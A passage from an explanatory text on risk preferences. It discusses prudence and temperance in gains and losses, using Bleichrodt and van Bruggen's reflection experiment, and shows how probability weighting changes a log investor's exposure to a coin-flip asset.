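They conclude that utility matters more than weighting, because the second row is closer to the first than the third is. Temperance does seem to come from utility in their data, but weighting alone, unlike utility alone, would make most people choose the prudent lottery. The way the probabilities were displayed also affected prudence. Their expected-utility model predicts that 60% would make the prudent choice with pie charts and 41% with column charts.

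In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not as levels of wealth. *Reflection for higher order risk preferences* (Bleichrodt and van Bruggen, 2018) reports an experiment in which 122 participants received €15 on arrival, so that they would see later outcomes as gains or losses from that sum. For each risk attitude, each participant made 12 choices involving losses and 12 involving gains.

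| Lotteries | Risk-averse choices | Prudent choices | Temperate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-50 gains | 83% | 56% | 40% |
| Gains with small probabilities | 87% | 66% | 45% |
| Losses | 48% | 40% | 70% |

Prudence and temperance both reversed between gains and losses. Too few of the participants facing gains were risk lovers to explain the intemperance in that group. Risk-averse participants were also no more likely than others to be temperate, though they would be if people simply liked to combine good with bad.

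Only the reversal in temperance is consistent with the reflection effect that Kahneman and Tversky found for risk aversion, although Bleichrodt and van Bruggen describe the reversal in prudence that way too. Reflection means that a person's preference between two lotteries of gains reverses when every gain becomes an equal loss. But turning gains into losses also turns the prudent lottery into the imprudent one, because the risk that was attached to the larger gain is now attached to the larger loss. These two changes cancel, so a person who is prudent for gains should remain prudent for losses. The imprudence in the last row therefore needs another explanation.

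If people do weight probabilities, this changes their investments as well as their lottery choices. With a positive exposure, a higher return means higher wealth, so the ranking of outcomes and the weights don't depend on the size of the exposure. The investor therefore acts like an expected-utility maximizer who uses the weights as probabilities. The expansion still holds if we compute the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis from the weights and the weighted mean is positive.

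The weights can greatly change the mean. For the even coin that returns +30% or −20%, giving the gain a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.5 lowers the mean from 5% to 1%. The log investor's exposure then falls from 0.83 to 0.17, a much larger change than prudence or temperance made for this asset. If she gives the better outcome of any position a weight below 0.4, she neither buys the asset nor sells it short, even though its true mean is positive.
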